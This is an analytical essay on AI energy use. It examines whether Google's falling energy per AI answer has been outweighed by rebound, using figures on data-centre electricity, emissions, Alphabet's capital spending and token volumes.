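Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, expect companies to reinvest efficiency gains almost completely. They argue that earlier online services eventually reached a limit because people have only so much time and attention, but that reasoning models have no such limit as long as extra computation improves their answers. They suggest that even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times more efficient, the gains would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider use.

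They also argue that efficiency gains are getting harder to find. Large data centres already have a PUE of around 1.1, for example, so they can save little more energy on cooling and other overhead. But the computing itself is still far from its physical limits. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that generating a token takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the theoretical minimum energy. Engineering problems will stop progress long before that minimum, but Google's 33-fold reduction in a year suggests that software and model design had not reached their limits by 2025.

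The claim that demand has no limit is the more important part of the argument, and Wiesner and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than an estimate of elasticity. Yang and Armour's tests with longer output limits suggest that more computation can keep improving an answer without being worth its cost, so a company may have good reason to stop adding computation well before a model's performance levels off.

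An elasticity above 1 also can't last forever. If prices fell tenfold every year and the elasticity stayed at 1.2, spending would grow by 58 per cent a year, or tenfold every five years. Eventually customers would run out of money to spend on AI, so the elasticity would have to fall. It could still stay above 1 long enough to raise energy use a lot.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) also treat rebound as a central risk in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. In *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source AI, Raza and colleagues argue that efficiency can't guarantee lower total use without governance and limits on demand. They say the conditions for a large rebound are in place, since energy per query has fallen while use has grown rapidly, but researchers cannot yet firmly establish that one caused the other.

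Litowitz and colleagues claim that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which amounts to an elasticity above 1. They cite the surge in demand after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. But the release also gave developers a better open-weight model and attracted a great deal of publicity, so the surge is weak evidence about the effect of price alone.

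Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, warns that the Jevons analogy "should not be converted into a law". Hill studies how organisations might use cheap AI to check their work, prompted by a model called Jev, which its maker named after Jevons. Use may hardly rise if there is little unmet demand, if extra checks add little value, or if people still have to spend time reviewing the results. In one of Hill's examples, a firm checking 10 per cent of its transactions could start checking all of them. After that tenfold increase, the firm would have no more transactions to check, but it could still apply more criteria to each one, as a search engine can add more reasoning to each answer.

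The size of the rebound affects which policies would work. If the rebound is 24 per cent, better efficiency still delivers about three-quarters of the expected saving, so efficiency standards would be useful. If it is 165 per cent, such standards would increase total energy use. Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes high enough to cover the environmental cost. A cap limits total energy use whatever the elasticity, but it can block valuable uses of AI if a government sets it too low.

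### Data centres in the 2010s

Data centres between 2010 and 2018 are the best-known counterexample to the Jevons paradox in computing. Wiesner and colleagues cite an estimate that computation grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level while electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, to roughly 205 TWh a year. This implies that the energy needed per unit of computation fell about sixfold.

The size of the rebound depends on how much computation people would have used without the efficiency gains, though this record is usually taken to show that it was small. If people would have wanted 6.5 times as much computation anyway, for smartphones and video streaming, data centres would have needed about 1,260 TWh in 2018 at the efficiency of 2010, and better efficiency saved 84 per cent of that. If cheaper computing caused all of the growth, electricity use would have stayed at its 2010 level without the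 gains, and the rebound was about 107 per cent. The truth probably lies between these two cases, since services such as video streaming became popular partly because computing had become cheap. The record proves that computing can grow very fast without raising electricity use much, but it can't show how large the rebound was.

The period of nearly flat electricity use also ended before the current AI boom. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, cite International Energy Agency figures in which growth sped up to 12 per cent a year from 2017. They attribute the change to cloud computing, social media and online video as well as AI. By 2024, data centres used about 415 TWh, twice the estimate for 2018. The two totals come from different studies, so the comparison is approximate.

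A sixfold gain in efficiency over eight years is about 25 per cent a year, roughly the same rate as the threefold gain Google reported for its data centres in the five years to 2025. On that evidence, the efficiency of whole data centres is still improving about as fast as it did in the 2010s. Computation grew by about 26 per cent a year then, so the efficiency gains offset almost all of the growth. Epoch AI recently put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, far more than a 25 per cent gain could offset.

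Energy per AI answer can fall much faster than that, which is the best reason to think AI search might repeat the experience of the 2010s. People can also type only so many questions and read only so many answers a day, just as they can watch only so much video. But a research agent can run dozens of searches for a single request without taking more of the user's time, so the comparison weakens as agents handle a larger share of searches.

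## Have total energy use and spending fallen?

Google's total energy use and spending have both risen sharply. Its data centres used 38 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, more than doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Google was reporting cheaper AI answers throughout this period.

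### Google's electricity use

Google's *Environmental Report 2025* (2025) gives annual figures for its data centres' electricity use up to 2024. The company's next annual report showed the increase for 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026).

| Year | Data-centre electricity (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
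| 2020 | 14.4 | – | – |
| 2021 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 2022 | 20.8 | 3.1 | 18% |
| 2023 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 2024 | 30.8 | 6.5 | 27% |
| 2025 | 42.6 | 11.8 | 38% |

Google's data-centre electricity use grew faster after 2023, when the company was adding language models to its main products. From 2020 to 2023, it grew by an average of 19 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 34 TWh in 2025, 8 TWh less than the actual figure. This difference is a crude measure of what changed after 2023, and AI may not account for all of it, because cloud computing or video could also have started growing faster.

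Google's total energy use, including offices and other facilities, rose from 32.2 TWh to 43.6 TWh in 2025. Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, says the company's total rose from 31 to 43 TWh, but those figures match the data centres alone.

These totals are firmer evidence than the figure for energy per prompt, which Google still acknowledges no outsider has verified. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers Alphabet's total energy use for 2025, which was 44.0 TWh including fuel and heating. The firm found nothing that needed a material correction, though its review was much less thorough than a full examination.

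Comparisons with other companies are harder. Joshi, who collects their disclosures, finds that Google uses far more electricity than Microsoft, and notes that Amazon stopped publishing its figures a few years ago. According to International Energy Agency figures in Google's *Energy and Sustainability*, data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and will use about 3 per cent in 2030. Google adds that data centres will account for about a tenth of the growth in world demand, less than industrial motors, air conditioning or electric vehicles.

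Google accounted for about 7 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024 (30.8 of 415 TWh). In 2025 its consumption grew at about three times the 12 per cent annual rate at which data-centre consumption had been growing worldwide.

### Emissions and electricity growth

Google reported that emissions from its data-centre energy fell by 12 per cent in 2024 while electricity use rose by 27 per cent (Brandt, 2025). In *Read Google's 10th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt wrote that the company had "decoupled" growth in its energy use from the associated carbon emissions.

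Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, repeated the claim a year later in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Brandt reported that operational emissions fell by 2 per cent in 2025 while electricity demand rose by 37 per cent, and wrote that these results "prove it's possible to decouple our rapid operational growth from our carbon footprint".

The published emissions support part of this claim. The table compares Google's figures for 2024 with those that Ernst & Young reviewed for 2025.

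| Emissions (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased energy, market-based | 3.1 | 2.8 | −8% |
| Purchased energy, location-based | 11.3 | 15.1 | +34% |
| Supply chain and other indirect sources | 12.1 | 15.9 | +32% |

The market-based figures account for the clean electricity Google buys. Location-based emissions rose almost exactly as fast as electricity use. The grids that supply Google emitted about 350 grams per kWh in both years, so the fall in market-based emissions came from Google's purchasing contracts.

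Those contracts don't always supply power when and where Google uses it. Carbon-free sources covered 65 per cent of the data centres' electricity hour by hour in 2025, down from 66 per cent, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

The published figures also show a larger fall in operational emissions than the 2 per cent Google reports. Including the small amount from fuel and refrigerants, the fall is 7 per cent. In 2025 Google moved emissions from cooling and other overhead at rented data centres from its operational total to its supply-chain total, and it probably recalculated its 2024 total to match. If so, the 2 per cent figure is the fairer comparison.

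The claim fails for Google's whole carbon footprint, which rose by 18 per cent in 2025 even with full credit for clean electricity, New Project Media reports. Most of these emissions come from the supply chain, where making servers and building data centres drove the increase. The footprint grew about half as fast as electricity use, so Google has only partly decoupled the two.

Lower emissions also don't show whether efficient AI saves electricity, because a company that signs a contract with a wind farm can report lower emissions while using the same amount of electricity.

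### Alphabet's spending

Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives capital expenditure for five quarters.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0 billion | +83% |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9 billion | +95% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7 billion | +107% |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9 billion | +100% |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | +114% |

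Alphabet's capital expenditure was 40 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. It exceeded the operating profit of the division that contains Search and YouTube by about $12 billion. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the final quarter, which would bring the year's total to about $200 billion.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Alphabet's was negative for the first time in its history in the second quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In the third quarter it was

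$42.3 billion − $51.4 billion = −$9.1 billion

Along with data centre spending, a 13 per cent fall in cash from operations reduced free cash flow. That fall came mainly from changes in items such as stock, unpaid customer bills and tax payments. If cash from operations had stayed at the previous year's $48.4 billion, free cash flow would have been about −$3 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new debt and $12.4 billion from new shares, which more than covered the gap.

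Alphabet has also promised to spend much more in future. Its purchase commitments and other obligations came to more than $800 billion in July, according to Fortune. By October they had reached $1.08 trillion, Rijo reports, and some extend past 2031.

This spending will raise electricity use later, because a company buys chips before it runs them. Foxconn estimates that a data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware costs $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $160 billion that Alphabet spent in the four quarters to September 2026 would buy 3.4 gigawatts of capacity, which would use about 30 TWh a year at full power. Actual use could be well below this, since data centres rarely run at full power and some of the money replaces old equipment. It could also be higher if Google's own chips cost less than Nvidia's. The electricity total for 2025 doesn't include most of the machines Alphabet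 is now paying for.

### Queries and tokens

Google tells investors the direction of query growth but not the number of queries. In October 2026, Pichai credited the company's AI investments for the fastest query growth in five years, according to *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The growth rate is unknown. His statement would fit a rise from 5 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 30 per cent, if the earlier rates were lower.

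Paid clicks are not a reliable guide to the number of queries. They grew by 8 per cent in the third quarter, below the 11 per cent for the first nine months of the year, while query growth was speeding up. Many queries bring no click on an ad, and AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary ones, so paid clicks and queries can grow at different rates.

Google's claim that most AI Mode queries are additional matters for energy use as well as income. An AI Mode query that replaces an ordinary search adds only the difference in energy between the two, while an additional query adds all the energy it uses.

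Google publishes more about its other AI services.

| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | More than 650 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens through Google's API | 7 billion a minute | Nearly 32 billion a minute |
| Tokens across all Google products | More than 1.3 quadrillion a month | – |

The 2025 figures for the app and the API come from Google (2025), and the later API figure comes from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model, so API tokens measure how much Google's customers use Gemini and exclude Google's own search answers. API token use grew about 4.5-fold in a year, and by 40 per cent in the latest three months alone.

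The count for all products is the only one that includes search. Alphabet (2025) reported it in October 2025 and said it had risen 20-fold in a year. Converting the API figure to the same unit shows how the two relate:

7 billion tokens a minute × 43,200 minutes in 30 days ≈ 0.3 quadrillion tokens a month

Customers' API use was a little under a quarter of the total. The other quadrillion tokens came from search, the Gemini app and every other Google product with a language model, and Google didn't say how many each used. A year later, the API was processing about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than all of Google's products together had processed in October 2025.

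Reasoning, longer documents and background searches all add tokens to a single request, so a 20-fold rise in tokens doesn't mean that people used AI 20 times as often.

### Can queries explain the extra electricity?

At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the extra 11.8 TWh would be enough for

11.8 TWh ÷ 0.24 Wh ≈ 49 trillion prompts

That is more than 130 billion a day, or about 16 for every person on Earth. Google handles far fewer. Morgan Stanley counted 3.3 trillion searches in 2022. The table shows how much of the increase AI answers could explain if that number had grown by half, to 5 trillion, in 2025.

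| Assumption | AI answers a year | Energy per answer | Total | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search in five gets an AI answer | 1 trillion | 0.24 Wh | 0.24 TWh | 2% |
| Every search gets one | 5 trillion | 0.24 Wh | 1.2 TWh | 10% |
| Every search gets one, with more energy each | 5 trillion | 0.86 Wh | 4.3 TWh | 36% |
| Energy needed to explain the whole increase | 5 trillion | 2.4 Wh | 11.8 TWh | 100% |

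The third row uses Garland and Heneghan's simulated average for answers based on retrieved documents, which is probably too high for AI Overviews. All the rows overstate growth because Google was already showing AI Overviews in 2024, and only the additional answers could raise electricity use above that year's level.

The Gemini app doesn't account for the gap. If each of its 650 million monthly users had sent five prompts every day, a generous assumption, they would have sent 1.2 trillion in a year. At 0.24 Wh each, those prompts would have used 0.3 TWh.

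The weak point in these calculations is the 0.24 Wh figure, which is a median for chatbot prompts, while the total depends on the mean. But even if every search had an AI answer, the mean would have to be about ten times that median for AI search to explain the whole increase. That is possible but unlikely, because short summaries make up a large part of the service.

Token counts provide a separate check on energy use. At the October 2025 rate, Google's products would process 15.6 quadrillion tokens in a year. In the tests described earlier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used as little as 0.16 joules per token, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, used about 2.4. Applying those figures to all of Google's tokens gives an annual total of 0.7 to 10 TWh.

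The upper figure is almost certainly too high because it counts all the tokens as output from a large model, although many must be input, which takes much less energy to process. It also uses the October rate, which was well above the average for 2025. However, including host machines, idle capacity and cooling would add perhaps 70 per cent. The range is too wide to identify the true total, but Google's language models could have used several times the 1.2 TWh in the second row of the table.

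At 0.03 cents each, AI answers to 5 trillion searches a year would cost $1.5 billion. At the 0.36 cents that analysts estimated in 2023, they would cost $18 billion. Even the larger sum is only about a ninth of the $160 billion that Alphabet invested in four quarters. Depreciation, the part of earlier purchases that a company counts as a cost each year, is a better comparison, because the cost of an answer also spreads the price of a chip over its life. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $33 billion a year. AI answers would cost about 5 per cent of that at 0.03 cents each, and a little over half at 0.36 cents. The true share is probably much nearer the lower figure, because the 2023 estimate predates the cost reductions that Google has reported.

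### What else uses the electricity?

Training and research are strong candidates. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If Google divided its AI computing the same way, training and research would use more than twice as much energy as serving. Google may well spend a larger share on serving, though, because it has far more users.

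Cloud customers are another. They run their own software in Google's data centres, including AI models unrelated to Gemini. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 103 per cent in the third. Most of that growth came too late to affect electricity use in 2025, but Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts had already grown by 46 per cent in the third quarter of that year alone, to $155 billion.

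Some of the increase has little to do with language models. In its report on 2024, Google attributed the growth in its electricity use to Google Cloud, Search and the wider reach of YouTube as well as to AI. It gave no figure for any of them.

Long agent tasks may matter more in future than they did in 2025. We estimated earlier that a research agent that reuses its stored results takes 9 Wh per task, so a billion tasks a month would take 0.1 TWh a year. Rijo reported in October 2026 that agents were only then coming to Search. Customers could already run agents through the API in 2025, so some of that year's tokens came from agents, but Google has not said how many.

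Google's total leaves out some of the energy related to its AI business. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other companies, and when a buyer runs them in its own data centre, the electricity appears in the buyer's accounts. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, probably in part because of these systems.

### Did efficiency cause the increase?

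Joshi thinks generative AI almost certainly caused the jump in electricity use, and accuses Google of "efficiency-washing", or using efficiency figures to play down its total impact. The criticism is partly right, because a fall in energy per prompt can't show that total energy use is under control, and Google's total has grown faster each year since 2023. But the totals don't show how much of the growth came from generative AI, and they can't show whether efficiency made the growth larger or smaller.

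For the Jevons paradox to hold, Google must have used more electricity than it would have used without the efficiency gains. It used 38 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Without efficiency gains that year, a 38 per cent increase in computing would have required the same amount of electricity. The paradox therefore holds for 2025 only if Google would have increased its computing by less than 38 per cent without those gains.

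Google's data centres have recently delivered about 25 per cent more computing per unit of electricity each year. On that basis, its computing grew by about 73 per cent in 2025 (1.38 × 1.25 ≈ 1.73). The table shows the effect of the efficiency gain under different assumptions about how much of this growth would have happened without it.

| Growth in computing without the gain | Electricity needed in 2025 | Effect of the gain |
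|---|---|---|
| 73% | 53 TWh | Saved about 11 TWh |
| 55% | 48 TWh | Saved about 5 TWh |
| 38% | 43 TWh | None |
| 20% | 37 TWh | Added about 6 TWh |

Every row ends with the same metered total for Google, 42.6 TWh, and the exact rate of improvement affects only the first row. Google has also published a sixfold gain over five years, or 43 per cent a year. At that rate, computing would have roughly doubled in 2025, but the 38 per cent threshold would not change.

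Google would probably have expanded quickly in any case. ChatGPT threatened its main business, and cloud customers wanted AI computing whether or not Gemini became cheaper to run. Alphabet has been willing to borrow money and sell shares to keep building, which suggests that higher costs alone would not have stopped it. With less efficient machines, it might have spent even more.

But efficiency also made some services possible. At the 7.9 Wh that Google's figures imply for the median Gemini prompt in May 2024, AI answers to 5 trillion searches would need about 40 TWh a year, nearly as much as all of Google's data centres used in 2025. Google would not have offered AI answers on that scale if each one had still used that much energy. A large part of the energy AI search uses today therefore probably depends on the efficiency gains, even though each answer uses much less than before.

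Brandt writes that more efficient hardware and software, together with clean electricity, avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. Google calculated this by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. If that scenario includes the same amount of computing, the estimate leaves out rebound. Google would have run fewer AI services if its chips were much less efficient, so its estimate of avoided emissions would then be too high.

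Such gains can go towards doing more work on the same machines. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve code, found a better way to assign work to the company's machines. The method recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, which Google says means that "more tasks can be completed on the same computational footprint".

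That is what one would expect from a company short of capacity. In July 2026 the shortage looked unlikely to end soon, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows* (2026). While the shortage lasts, Google's total electricity use depends mainly on how fast it can open new sites.

This is the most likely explanation for the recent totals, but it leaves open why Alphabet invested as much as it did. Cheaper answers may have made new data centres look more profitable and led Alphabet to build more of them, or they may have let it build fewer than it would otherwise have needed. Capital expenditure rose every quarter while the cost of serving Gemini fell, which is consistent with either possibility.

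### Data that could separate cause from coincidence

The most useful disclosure would be a yearly breakdown of Google's electricity use by activity, covering search answers, the Gemini app, training, cloud customers and everything else. Google probably has much of the data already, because it meters the machines that answer Gemini prompts. If it also published the number of answers per year, readers could calculate the mean energy per answer, which would replace most of the estimates above.

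A breakdown would show where the electricity went, but not what Google would have done with less efficient models. Google's internal capacity plans could help establish that. Suppose engineers unexpectedly halved the computation per answer in March. If Google then cut its order for chips, the gain saved energy. If Google kept the order the same and loosened its rules for showing AI Overviews, the gain went to other uses. A larger order would point towards the Jevons paradox, provided nothing else had changed.

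Google could also run an experiment on a small random sample of searches, halving the serving cost used by the software that decides when to show an AI answer. Comparing these with other searches would show how many more AI answers a lower cost produces. The quality and speed of the answers would have to stay the same, since users respond to both. The experiment would measure only the short-run effect within search, because a small sample would not change how many data centres Google builds.

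Outsiders have fewer options. They could check whether AI answers become more common soon after Google cuts its costs or after a competitor releases a new product. They could also compare companies whose efficiency improved at different rates, but that would require several years of matching figures for energy per query, number of queries and total electricity use. No large AI company has published all three.
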